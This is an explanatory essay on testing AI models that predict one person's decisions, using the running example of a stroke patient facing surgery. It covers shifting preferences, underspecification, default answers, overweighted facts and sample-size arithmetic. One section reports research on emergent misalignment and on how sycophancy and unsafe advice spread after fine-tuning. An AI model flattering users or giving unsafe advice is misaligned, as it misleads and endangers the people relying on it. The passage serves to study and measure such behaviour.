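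If the woman's preferences drifted over the years, a model of her should give the most weight to her latest letters, but if she wavered around a settled view, all ten years of letters might be a better guide than the last one.

Some of her priorities were probably also more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* tracked how important various goals were to frail older people over 24 weeks. The importance of staying independent was stable for 86 percent of them, but the importance of living longer was stable for only 61 percent. The operation requires a trade-off between these two goals.

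### Misjudging life after illness

Some changes of mind happen because people were wrong about how they would feel. I.M. Matters (2012), a magazine for physicians, describes two such errors. One is focalism, which means thinking only about what an illness would take away and forgetting how much would stay the same. The other is overlooking "buffering", in which humour, denial and other ways of coping protect people from emotional suffering. Both errors tend to make healthy people expect life with a disability to be worse than it turns out to be.

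A calculation shows how this could reverse the woman's choice. Let her life after a successful operation be worth 1 to her, death 0, and her life as it is now *u*. If the operation has a 90% chance of success and otherwise kills her, accepting is worth 0.9 on average, so she should accept if *u* is below 0.9. At 70, she might have imagined life after a stroke as worth 0.5 and said she would take the risk. At 74, having got used to that life, she might value it at 0.95 and refuse. Her attitude to risk would be the same both times, but a model that had learned perfectly from her letters would repeat her mistake about *u*.

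People also mispredict their choices because they fail to foresee how fear, excitement or other strong emotions will change what they want. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* calls this a "hot/cold empathy gap" and cites an experiment in which people in a "hot" state took more risks and made poorer use of information. So while adaptation might make the woman more cautious than she expected, her emotions in the moment could make her less cautious.

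People can also reach the same choice for new reasons, or keep their reasons and choose differently. Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021), in *Same, same, but different*, found both kinds of change among older adults who discussed their future care. If the woman had refused an operation at 60 because she was raising a grandchild, that refusal would be weak evidence of what she would choose at 74. A tester who records only yes or no would miss her reason for refusing.

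### When there may be no single right answer

When a person changes her mind, the tester may have recorded the wrong answer, but there may also be no single answer to record. Suppose the woman would have accepted at 70 and would refuse after two years of living with the stroke. Both choices are hers, and it isn't obvious that either should count as what "she" would choose.

Even at a single moment, the question "what would she choose if she could?" doesn't specify the conditions under which she chooses. If she could talk again, she would be less disabled and the operation would have less to offer her, so we have to imagine that she can speak for an hour and knows she will then lose the ability again. We also have to specify who explains the operation to her and whether she has slept. If she would accept in some of these versions and refuse in others, neither "she would accept" nor "she would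 refuse" is true in general.

She might also have had no view until someone asked her. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025) reports two experiments in which people's moral choices shifted towards rules they had just learned. The researchers take this as a sign that people's idea of morality is "continually under construction". If the woman would have formed her preference while talking to the surgeon, there was no preference for a model to find beforehand.

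One response is to decide whether the earlier or the later self's choice counts. Giving priority to the earlier self respects the view she held when she could still think the decision through, but the later self has to live with the result and may know more about what that life is like. Testing a model of the earlier self requires answers that people gave shortly before they lost the capacity to decide. To test a model of the later self, researchers could build models from people's records from before a stroke and compare the predictions with what those people choose after they recover enough to say. But people who recover may want different things from those who don't.

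A second response is to correct the person's mistakes while keeping their values. The woman's estimate of *u* was a prediction about her own life, and it could be wrong by her own standards. On this view, her real choice isn't automatically the right target either. A student with 20 seconds to decide about live mice may choose less carefully than one who answers calmly on paper. The tester would have to tell people how others have adapted to similar illnesses, give them time, and ask again. It would also help to give different people the same facts in different orders. If the order changes what they decide, reflection doesn't lead to one answer, and the tester has to explain why one version of that reflection should count.

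This approach works less well if illness changes what people value, because such a change isn't a mistake anyone can correct. For example, someone who used to care most about independence may come to care more about company.

A third response is to treat the target as a probability. In the theory that Quinlan and Cohen favour, the value that a person gives an option varies from moment to moment. If two options are far apart in value, the person chooses quickly and consistently. If they are close, the person is slow and may choose differently next time. The thing to predict is then the chance *q* that she accepts. If a model predicts a chance *p*, its Brier score is on average

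(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part is the model's error, and the second is the person's own variability, which no model can remove.

One answer per person isn't enough to test such forecasts. For example, each of 100 patients might have a 50 percent chance of accepting, while in another group of 100, half would always accept and half would always refuse. A model that predicts 50 percent for everyone scores 0.25 in both groups. It is the best possible model of the first group, but it can't distinguish the patients in the second who would accept from those who would refuse. Asking everyone again would reveal the difference, since about half of the first group and all of the second would repeat their answers.

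People who are asked again may remember their first answer and stick to it, or deliberately choose the other option, as many participants did after watching the shocks. Spreading several similar cases over weeks would help with both problems, if the person sees the cases as equivalent. The tester also has to decide what should vary between occasions, because a 70 percent chance of choosing an option across different moods isn't the same as a 70 percent chance across different ways of asking.

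The woman's family should also ask whether the model's 70 percent means that she would waver or that she had a firm view her letters don't show clearly. If she had a firm view, finding more of her papers could reveal it, but if she would waver, no amount of evidence would make the answer a definite yes.

A fourth response is to accept that sometimes there is no answer. A test would then have to let people say they are undecided, and check whether the model makes no prediction in the same cases. In the study of frail older people, 8 percent answered "don't know" when asked how important it was to extend their lives, compared with 3 percent across all six goals. A test that forced them to choose would have recorded preferences they may not have had. If the woman would have been undecided too, substituted judgment can't settle the matter, and her family and doctors would have to decide on other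 grounds, such as which option is better for her now.

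## Why do persona models fail in situations unlike their training data?

Even if the woman with the stroke would have made a definite choice about the operation, the model of her may predict it wrongly, because her letters contain no choices about surgery. Its prediction may instead come from what the base model outputs for patients in general, from one or two facts about her that it weighs too heavily, or from side effects of training. A tester can look for signs of each before anyone relies on the prediction.

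### When two rules fit every recorded choice

Suppose a man's records contain five decisions.

| Decision | Risky? | Needs a loan? | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a restaurant with a bank loan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Buy shares with borrowed money | Yes | Yes | No |
| Buy a half-built flat on a mortgage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Take a steady job at the town hall | No | No | Yes |
| Put savings in a fixed-rate account | No | No | Yes |

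Two persona models both reproduce five decisions a man has made, but one has learned that he avoids risk and the other that he avoids debt. Then a doctor offers him a risky operation that his insurance covers in full. The risk model predicts that he will refuse, and the debt model predicts that he will accept.

Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. The data fit several rules equally well, and the rules disagree about new cases. To see why more data may not help, suppose he accepts an option whenever

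benefit > *a* × risk + *b* × debt

where risk and debt are each 1 or 0. In his records the two always have the same value, so his choices can only reveal the sum *a* + *b*. Say the sum is 10 and the operation is worth 6 to him. Because it is risky but free, he accepts if *a* is below 6 and refuses if it is above 6, and his records allow any value from 0 to 10. A hundred more decisions of the same kind would measure the sum more precisely and still leave *a* unknown.

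Held-out questions would not expose the problem either, because both models would answer them correctly. A single decision that involves risk but no debt would be more useful, such as whether he went on a climbing trip that he could pay for from savings.

*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* shows that choosing between rules requires real decisions to check them against. It considered six traits that might explain which products people buy and kept two, restraint in spending and a taste for unusual brands. It then compared two rules for combining them by checking each against real purchase decisions. Using the better rule and only seven survey answers per person, a small language model predicted about 62 percent of new people's decisions about new products. The same model predicted about 57 percent when it read the full survey record. People repeated 85 percent of their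 own decisions. Nobody can compare rules this way for the man's operation, because he has never made a similar decision.

To detect underspecification, a tester can build several models from the same record, varying the wording, the selection of passages or the random starting point. The tester keeps the models that match the person's known choices equally well and tests them all on the new case. If their predictions differ, the record does not determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that it does, because models made from one base model may all give the same default answer.

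### What carries over from one task to another

Underspecification would matter less if people were consistent enough for their choices in one area to predict their choices in others. Most tests of persona models provide little evidence about whether people are this consistent. For example, *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that the held-out questions in Twin-2K-500 come from the same survey as the answers in the model's input.

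In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 601 US residents complete tasks from two of four categories: learning from rewards, trading off risk and delay, recognizing patterns, and sharing money with others. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's choices in another, and tested it on people outside the training data. As a check, they replaced the person's record of choices with somebody else's, or left it out.

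The model's score was the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to people's actual choices. Undoing the logarithm turns this score into a typical probability, where higher is better.

| Category of the new task | Person's own record (%) | Someone else's record (%) | No record (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 46 | 45 | 44 |
| Risk and delay | 45 | 42 | 41 |
| Recognizing patterns | 46 | 46 | 45 |
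| Sharing money | 34 | 33 | 32 |

The person's own record helped in all four categories, although for patterns the gain over a stranger's record rounds to zero. It helped most with risk and delay, the category closest to a medical decision. The gains are small partly because the model could also see the person's earlier choices in the new task, so the record from the other task had less to add.

The benefit shrank further when the new task was missing from the training data altogether. Compared with a version not trained on linked tasks, the model then did better on nine of the twelve tasks, mostly by tiny margins. It did worse on a one-off choice between a safer and a riskier lottery, which is probably the task most like the woman's decision. A person's behavior elsewhere therefore provides some information about their choices in a new setting, but extracting it seems to require many other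 people's choices in both settings.

### The base model fills in a typical answer

A model will usually still answer a question when the person's data contains nothing relevant to it. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) tested what such answers look like. They built personas from 31 facts about real people who took part in the European Social Survey, and had GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each person. For 1,000 of these personas, they removed the three facts that best predicted the model's answers to each question.

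Answers became more concentrated on average when the personas included less information. The share of personas given the most common answer rose from 45 to 55 percent on average. For life satisfaction, it rose by more than 26 percentage points after income, health and main activity were removed. Answers about interest in politics, however, became somewhat less concentrated. Nothing in the output showed that information was missing, but the prompt allowed only one of the listed answers, so the model had no way to indicate uncertainty.

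The base model's typical answer can also differ from what most people say. Even when given all 31 facts, GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" in politics for 89 percent of personas, while only 33 percent of the real people gave that answer. So the woman's family can't assume that a model without relevant information will at least predict what most patients would choose.

The simplest check is to ask the base model the same question without any personal data. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) does this 500 times per question, once for every respondent in its sample, to get a distribution of default answers. If the woman's model and the base model both give a 70 percent chance of acceptance, her letters may have contributed nothing. But she might just agree with the default, so the tester should repeat the check on questions where her known answers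 differ from it.

If a language model first condenses ten years of letters into a profile for the persona model to use, it may also fill gaps in the profile with typical traits. *Synthetic Personalities* cites evidence that bias grows as language models write more of a persona's description.

### A few facts carry too much weight

Personal data can also influence a model too strongly. In their main study, in October 2026, Suchecki and Florès had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each answer every question as each of 14,000 people, 500 from each of 28 countries. The models received 31 facts about each person: their country, nine circumstances such as age, education and health, and 21 ratings of personal values such as following rules or caring for nature. The questions covered trust, politics, immigration, climate, religion and similar topics.

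The researchers then used regression to measure how well the 31 facts predicted the people's answers and how well they predicted the models' answers. The first two rows below are in units of the variance of the people's answers.

| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that the 31 facts explain | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Variance that they don't explain | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
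| Correlation with the person's own answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Effective number of independent patterns in the 15 answers | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

The persona determines the model's answer far more strongly than it determines the real person's, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. Noise in the human answers could explain this gap only if it made up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical answer.

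Some over-determination is harmless, since any good predictor leaves out the noise in people's answers. But these 31 facts explain a variance of only 0.19 in people's answers, so the best predictions from them would have that same variance. The facts explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance in the models' answers, so the models exaggerated the differences between people.

This makes individual predictions worse. A regression trained on other people's answers, using the same 31 facts, reached a correlation of 0.44 with each person's own answers. The models had lower correlations and their answers were widely spread, so their squared errors would be larger than those from predicting the average answer for everyone, by roughly 35 percent for Gemini and 21 percent for GPT-5-mini. This holds even after correcting the models' average answer to each question.

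The models gave the most weight to facts that resembled the question. On whether the government should reduce income differences, a person's rating of equal treatment accounted for 67 percent of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 14 percent in people's own answers, where country mattered most. On whether children should learn obedience, GPT-5-mini relied mainly on how the person had rated following rules. For that question, the facts produced more variation in the models' answers than the total variation in people's answers.

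The models differed from people in how much total weight the facts received and in which facts received it. They did not use fewer facts than are needed to predict people. The most important fact supplied about 36 percent of the predictable variation for both people and GPT-5-mini.

Both models are small and outdated, and a list of ratings is a cruder source than a box of letters. Still, the same thing could happen with the woman's model. If she often wrote that she hated depending on others, it might treat every medical question as one about independence, even though she had other concerns too.

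A tester can detect this by changing one fact about the person, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the shift in the model's answer with how much real people's answers differ with that fact. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measures the shift in log odds, ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability of an answer. If changing "widowed" to "married" raises the chance of accepting an operation from 60 to 80 percent, the log odds rise from 0.41 to 1.39, a shift of 0.98. The study also found that further training strengthens some of these effects more than others, so a check on the base model doesn't show how large they are in a fine-tuned one.

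Removing a single fact can hide its influence, because a related fact may replace it. When Suchecki and Florès withheld only the strongest fact, the second strongest took its place on 13 of 15 questions. A tester who sees little change might wrongly conclude that the removed fact had no influence.

### The base model leans towards the textbook answer

Base models learn largely from text, and what people write about how decisions should be made often differs from how they make them. *Judge AI* compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges in an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn designed in 2016. Each judge decided an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. An earlier ruling, or precedent, supported upholding the conviction in some versions and reversing it in others. The defendant either regretted the violence or publicly ridiculed the court, a difference that was not supposed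 to affect the legal question. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times.

GPT-4o and the judges differed most clearly when the defendant was remorseful but precedent supported the conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, and 91 percent of law students upheld it, but only 40 percent of the judges did. Overall, GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent regardless of sympathy for the defendant, while the judges responded to sympathy and did not reliably follow precedent. Only about eight judges saw each version of the case, so the individual percentages are rough, but the overall difference between GPT-4o and the judges was statistically clear.

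Prompting did not fix this:

- When GPT-4o had to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 17 or 18 in every version.
- When the prompt explained that judges are influenced by sympathy and told GPT-4o to consider it, its written reasons mentioned the defendant's remorse and dismissed it.
- When told to decide as a legal realist, someone who holds that judges weigh more than the law, it still upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction every time and supplied policy reasons for doing so.

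Only one prompt made GPT-4o's answers depend on how sympathetic the defendant was. That prompt asked GPT-4o to assess the lower court as a scholar, and according to the paper, GPT-4o then agreed more often with the conviction of the *sympathetic* defendant, the opposite of what the judges did.

*Judge AI* suggests that the training data mostly contain the official account of judging, in which judges apply rules. The judges' explanations fit that account, since none mentioned sympathy. A model trained on their opinions would therefore learn their stated reasons and might miss what influenced their decisions. Three judges also voted against the reasoning they had just written down, which GPT-4o never did.

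Newer models were not generally closer to the judges than GPT-4o was. Of 14 reruns with different models and settings, 12 were closer to the students. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of upholding convictions differed from the judges' by about 59 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. However, Llama 4 Scout and one of two GPT-4.1 runs responded to sympathy as the judges did. *Judge AI* suggests that these models used cues missing from the summaries given to GPT-4o, but this is doubtful because GPT-4o also received the documents containing those cues in full.

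*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), a follow-up to *Judge AI*, tested GPT-5 on a dispute about which state's law applies to a car accident. Sixty-one federal judges had decided the same case in an earlier experiment. GPT-5 made no legal errors, while the judges departed from the correct outcome significantly more often. GPT-5 may therefore be a better judge, but it is a worse model of these judges because it doesn't reproduce their departures from the law. Newer, stronger models could behave differently.

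Neither experiment gave the model data about a particular judge, so they don't show whether such data could overcome the pull. In the study of Supreme Court dissents, profiles of individual justices only partly overcame a similar pull.

The base model's habits can make it more rational than people in some ways but not in others. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that language models that reason before answering follow the axioms of rational choice more consistently than models that don't, and treat probabilities nearly at face value. But according to *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), language models give too much weight to small probabilities in described lotteries, as people do. Either habit, coming from the base model rather than the woman, could affect how her model treats a one-in-ten risk of death.

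A tester can look for this pull toward the textbook answer by asking questions on which people often depart from it. It helps to vary a detail that should not matter but does matter to the person, such as whether a doctor is kind. If the person's answers change with the detail but the model keeps giving the textbook answer, the base model's training is the likely cause of the mismatch.

### Fine-tuning changes behaviour on other subjects

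Fine-tuning on a person's writing can change a model's answers on subjects that the writing never mentions. In *Emergent misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on computer code with security flaws, and some of the resulting models behaved harmfully in conversations unrelated to code.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a pattern in how far such changes spread. By "persona" they mean a trait, such as giving unsafe advice or flattering users excessively (sycophancy), and they do not study models of individual people. Their basic measure is

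persona elicitation rate = responses that show the trait ÷ responses sampled

with another language model judging which responses show it. They fine-tuned five open models on answers that showed a trait in one domain, such as unsafe medical advice. They then measured the rate in that domain and in others, such as advice on do-it-yourself repairs, and repeated this with many different training settings.

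For each pair of domains, the results fell close to one line:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the other domain) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 98 percent becomes 2. Suppose, for example, that α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50 percent of medical questions would then give them to 31 percent of repair questions. If the medical rate were 84 percent, the repair rate would be 54 percent, and if the medical rate were 98 percent, the repair rate would be about 76 percent.

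A single line described all five models well, explaining at least 90 percent of the variance for all 14 pairs of domains in the main analysis. Sycophancy was about as common in new domains as in the training domain. Unsafe advice usually spread less.

Common ways of restraining training, such as limiting the size or complexity of the changes to the weights, reduced the spread of a trait to other domains mainly by making the model learn less of the trait. For unsafe advice, updating only the last three layers of the network let a model learn the trait well in one domain with less spread to others. This made no real difference for sycophancy.

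The line is less reliable for a model whose results were not used to fit it. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's results from the other four, the median share of variance explained was 94 percent for sycophancy but only 67 percent for unsafe advice. OLMo-3 was a clear exception. After it was trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others. Each pair of domains also needs its own line, so someone has to measure the trait in the new domain before using the line to make predictions there.

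It is unknown whether one person's traits spread in the same way. If they do, a model trained on the woman's cautious letters about money might also become cautious about surgery, even if she was bold about her health. How cautious it became would depend partly on the base model and on which layers the developer trained, neither of which is a fact about her.

A tester can detect such side effects by asking the model about subjects missing from the letters, before and after fine-tuning. To help explain any change, the tester can fine-tune a second copy on a stranger's letters. A change that appears in both copies probably comes from fine-tuning itself rather than from anything specific to the woman.

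### Old records

A record can also become outdated, because people change and so do the choices they face. An operation that meant six weeks in hospital when the woman refused it may now mean two nights. Her letter might only mention "the operation", and a model could easily treat the two versions as the same. A base model that finished training before the newer version existed may also describe the older one.

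A tester can measure how the age of records affects accuracy by building a model from a person's records up to a certain year and comparing its accuracy on choices made one, three and five years later. The later choices may be harder to predict, so the tester should also predict them with a second model built from the same number of more recent records. If the second model is much more accurate, the difference is due to the age of the first model's records.

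### Small errors over many steps

Errors can accumulate when a model acts on someone's behalf. Suppose arranging the woman's care after the operation takes her model 20 steps of booking, paying and replying to messages. At each step, the model has a 1 percent chance of doing something she would not have done. If the errors don't affect one another, the expected number of wrong steps is 20 × 0.01, or 0.2.

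But an early error can change everything that follows. If the model books a private clinic that she would never have chosen, the next messages will be about deposits and room upgrades, and her letters contain nothing like them. In the worst case, every step after the first error is also wrong. With *T* steps and a small error rate ε, the expected number of wrong steps is then about

ε × *T*(*T* + 1) ÷ 2

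which is about two in this example, ten times as many as before. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples it. Real cases should usually be less extreme, since a daughter or a receptionist may notice the mistake.

Persona models can also make more errors in conversation than in a questionnaire. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tested whether language models stick to personas assigned to them. The median model kept to the persona's food preferences in 81 percent of survey trials but only 49 percent of chat trials, where suggestions from others easily swayed the models. Models kept to the persona's values and attitudes to risk more consistently, at 71 percent or more in every format. These personas were not based on real people, so the figures don't measure how well models predict a real person's choices.

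A test won't show how a model's errors compound if it corrects the model after every step. In the test by Asano and colleagues, for example, the model sees what the person really chose before it predicts the next choice. To measure compounding, a tester has to run the task twice, once with corrections and once with the model continuing from its own actions, and compare the errors at later steps. After a mistake, the uncorrected run may reach situations the person never faced, so the tester has to ask the person what they would do there.

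## How would one test a model of one particular person?

Nobody can now properly test the model of the woman who had the stroke, because she can no longer say whether its predictions are right. But suppose her sister, who is 71 and well, has a model made from her letters, emails and a long interview. She wants to find out, while she can still answer questions, how far her husband should rely on the model if she falls ill too. Each of the studies described so far tried some of the steps below, but none carried out all of them for one person.

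### Fixing the question and freezing the model

The sister and the tester first write down which decisions the model is for. "Medical decisions" is too broad, since it covers everything from flu jabs to life support. A usable definition would be decisions about treatments that carry at least a 1 percent risk of death or lasting disability. They also specify what the model should predict, for example what the person being modelled would decide after hearing the doctor's explanation and sleeping on it. They put the scoring measures, the comparisons and the pass mark in the same document, so that nobody can choose them after seeing the results.

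Then the tester freezes the model's weights and the rest of its configuration. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, argues that a decision to use AI concerns a whole configured system, including its prompts, tools, permissions and data. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) treats prompts and sampling settings as part of the measuring instrument. The tester should also fix several wordings of each question in advance and average the model's answers over them. When Pochampally asked language models the same question in five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which one model chose to act changed by up to 52.5 percentage points.

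If the company behind the base model replaces it, the old results no longer apply to the model in use. Srivastava proposes giving each result an expiry date and repeating the tests that a change affects. Nobody has yet shown that this procedure leads to better decisions, but some rule of this kind is needed for a model that may sit unused for ten years.

### Scenarios at increasing distance from the record

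The test should include cases close to what the sister wrote about and cases far from it. Suppose she once refused a knee replacement and explained why in several letters.

| Distance | Scenario | What her record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Near | A replacement for the other knee | Her reasons for refusing the first one |
| Middle | A heart operation followed by months in a nursing home | The same concerns, about a different treatment |
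| Far | A drug that prolongs life but dulls the memory | Remarks about old age, nothing about memory |
| Outside | Joining a trial of an untested treatment | Nothing that bears on the choice |

Two readers who have not seen the model's predictions can do the grading. For each scenario, they search the record and note whether it states her answer, implies it or has no bearing on it. Software that measures text similarity is a poor substitute because it can miss the letter that reveals the most about her answer.

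The tester then reports the results separately for each distance, much as *EpiPersona* (2026) does for cases that are more and less similar to a user's earlier ones. Suppose the model beats the typical answer by 20 points on the near cases, 10 on the middle ones and 2 on the far ones. Her husband would have little reason to consult it about the untested treatment, even though its average lead might look respectable.

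### Recording answers, probabilities and real decisions

The sister answers every scenario before the model does. She doesn't see its predictions until the test is over, because they could influence her later answers. She can answer "undecided". She also says how sure she is, gives her main reason, and says how bad it would be if somebody chose the opposite for her. A few weeks later, she answers the scenarios again in a different order.

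The model should answer with probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, the tester can read the probability from the base model's output or ask the question many times and count the answers. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) shows why these probabilities need checking. In the study, small language models predicted whether each of 783 users of a Luxembourg news site would like or dislike a comment, given that user's earlier reactions. The larger model was right 54 percent of the time, while predictions based only on the user's past share of likes were right 59 percent of the time. The model's average confidence was about 75 percent when it was right and 72 percent when it was wrong, so its confidence barely helped identify which predictions to trust. Its Brier score was 0.294, worse than the 0.25 it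 would have got by always giving a 50 percent chance.

Fine-tuning on the reactions of more than 3,000 other users raised accuracy to 76 percent and brought the model's confidence close to its accuracy. That is encouraging, but it required tens of thousands of reactions of the same kind the model was predicting, and no such collection exists for operations.

Hypothetical scenarios leave out real stakes and action, so the tester also keeps a log of real decisions. Whenever a doctor offers the sister a choice, such as a new medicine, a scan or a tooth extraction, the tester records the frozen model's prediction and seals it before she decides. The log has to include every such choice, because the ones she remembers to mention may be unusual. Most will be minor, and there may be only five or ten a year, but they are the only part of the test in which her choices have real consequences for her.

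### What to compare the model with

An accuracy figure means little by itself, so the tester scores six other predictors on the same scenarios.

| Predictor | What it uses | What follows if it does as well as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical answer | Answers from about 100 people of her age | The model's accuracy may have nothing to do with her |
| Demographics only | The same base model, given her age, sex, education and so on | Her letters add nothing to her demographic type |
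| Another person's data | The same model, given a stranger's record | The content of her record doesn't matter |
| Search without generation | Passages from her record, read by someone who doesn't know her | Her husband could read the passages instead |
| Husband or close friend | What they know about her | The model is useful mainly if neither is available |
| Her own earlier answer | Her first answer to the same scenario | The model is about as accurate as she is consistent |

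Finding the typical answer requires a new survey, because nobody else has answered scenarios written for the sister. The survey is worth running because predicting the average answer can beat a persona model, as Ahn and colleagues found in all four of their datasets.

The comparison with other people's data needs more than one stranger. The tester could find 19 people of similar age, sex, education and politics, build a model from each person's record in the same way as the sister's, and have all 20 models predict the sister's answers. If it made no difference whose record a model used, the sister's model would have a one-in-20 chance of being the most accurate. This gives a test of statistical significance for a single person, which the correlation across people cannot provide.

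Her husband should predict her answers without consulting her or the model. For a random half of the scenarios, he can then look at the model's prediction and revise his own. If the revisions make him more accurate, that is direct evidence that the model helps when used the way the family would use it. The revisions could also make him less accurate if he gives up good guesses because the model's predictions are worded confidently.

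Her own earlier answers are a benchmark and not a rival, since none exist for questions that nobody has asked her.

When two predictors face the same scenarios, only the scenarios that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, recommends McNemar's test, which uses exactly these cases. Suppose that out of 60 scenarios, the model and the husband are both right on 40 and both wrong on 8, the model alone is right on 9, and the husband alone is right on 3. The model's accuracy is 82 percent and the husband's is 72 percent. But a fair coin tossed 12 times splits at least as unevenly as 9 to 3 about 15 percent of the time, so this result does not show that the model is better.

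### Pairs that differ in one feature

The sister refused the knee replacement partly because she would have had to recover in a nursing home. To test whether the model has learned this, the tester writes two versions of a scenario that differ only in where she recovers, at home in the first and in a nursing home in the second. If she accepts the first version and refuses the second, the model should predict both choices.

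A model can have high overall accuracy on such pairs and still miss every change in the person's answers. Suppose there are 20 pairs, and she gives different answers to the two versions in five of them. A model that always gives the same answer to both versions could be right on all 30 answers in the other 15 pairs and on one answer in each of these five, for a total of 35 out of 40, or 88 percent.

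Pochampally found this pattern in a test of when AI agents should ask before acting. A simple keyword rule agreed with human annotators on 69.1 percent of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten language models. But its decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, while the models' decisions changed in the intended direction in 46 to 71 percent of pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, to show that this could happen. The language model with the highest agreement didn't respond to higher stakes in any of the 12 pairs that varied them.

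Changing only one feature is hard. On review, 13 of Pochampally's 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else. In the sister's case, moving her recovery to a nursing home may also suggest that she is more seriously ill, or that her husband can't cope. Asking the person being modelled why she changed her answer would reveal this.

The tester should also include pairs that differ in something most people care about and she doesn't, such as the cost to her heirs, and the model's answer should stay the same across each pair. Without such pairs, a model that reacts as most people do could pass. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* reports an example from a classic framing experiment, in which two groups read different descriptions of the same choice. The difference between the groups was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among their persona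 models, so the models reproduced the effect fairly well. But within each group, the correlation between people's answers and their models' predictions was 0.003, so the predictions were practically no help in telling who gave which answer.

### Cases in which she departs from the typical answer

If nearly everyone accepts a treatment and the sister does too, a correct prediction is little evidence that the model captures anything particular to her. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the general point, about safety tests, that a result is informative only to the extent that its probability differs between the hypotheses being compared.

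Suppose one kind of model captures how a particular person answers, and another captures only how most people answer. When she gives the typical answer, each might be right 95 percent of the time, so a correct prediction doesn't help us tell which kind we have. When she gives a different answer, the first kind might be right 60 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. The first kind is then six times as likely to be right, so three or four correct predictions of her atypical answers are stronger evidence that we have the first kind than any number of correct predictions of her typical ones.

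The tester can find these cases by having the sister and the survey panel answer a large pool of scenarios, then picking those where her answer differs from that of most of the panel. It also helps to look for cases where she disagrees with people who share her ideology, because persona models tend to exaggerate how closely people's views follow their ideology. For example, if the sister is devout but would refuse life support, the test should include that case.

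An unusual answer is more likely than a usual one to reflect a slip or a passing mood. The tester should therefore ask the person the same questions twice, using her first answers to choose the test cases and her second answers to score the model's predictions. If she departs from the majority the first time but agrees with it the second time, the model shouldn't be penalized for predicting the majority's answer.

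A test that contains many departures also gives a misleading overall accuracy. Suppose the model is right on 60 percent of departures and 90 percent of other cases. If the test has equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 75 percent. If she really departs from the typical answer in one decision out of five, its accuracy in use would be

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84%

and the typical answer would be right 80 percent of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes the same correction for AI systems in general, weighting each class of test case by how often it occurs in use.

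### How many decisions are enough?

Suppose the model makes no errors at all in *n* decisions. If its true error rate is ε and the decisions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

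| Decisions without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Drug regulators apply the same rule to side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, stresses that a drug may still cause side effects that did not occur in a trial.

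A model that predicts 30 decisions without an error could still be wrong about one decision in ten. If it gets one of the 30 wrong, the upper bound on its error rate rises to about 15 percent. Kaur's calculations show that such tests quickly lose statistical power as errors become rarer. After 520 trials without an error, the odds that the true rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 have fallen by only about a quarter.

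Even an excellent model is unlikely to have a clean record, because the sister's own answers are inconsistent. If she repeats 85 percent of her answers when asked again, a model that also matches 85 percent of her second answers has less than a 1 percent chance of matching 30 in a row. The arithmetic is more useful for decisions on which she was sure of her answer and gave it twice. A mismatch on one of these is clearly the model's error, and these are also the decisions in which an error would wrong her most.

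**Related decisions**

The formula assumes independent decisions. Suppose the tester writes six scenarios and makes five versions of each by changing the age, the hospital or the odds. If the model has misunderstood what she thinks about nursing homes, it may get all five versions of that scenario wrong, and if it has understood, it may get all five right. A standard correction from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) recommends for tests of language models, is

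effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + ρ(*k* − 1)]

where *k* is the number of versions per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. With 30 decisions, five versions and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 10, and the upper bound rises from about 10 to about 26 percent. At a correlation of 1, the 30 decisions count as six. (The correction was designed for averages, so it gives only a rough idea of the bound for a clean record.)

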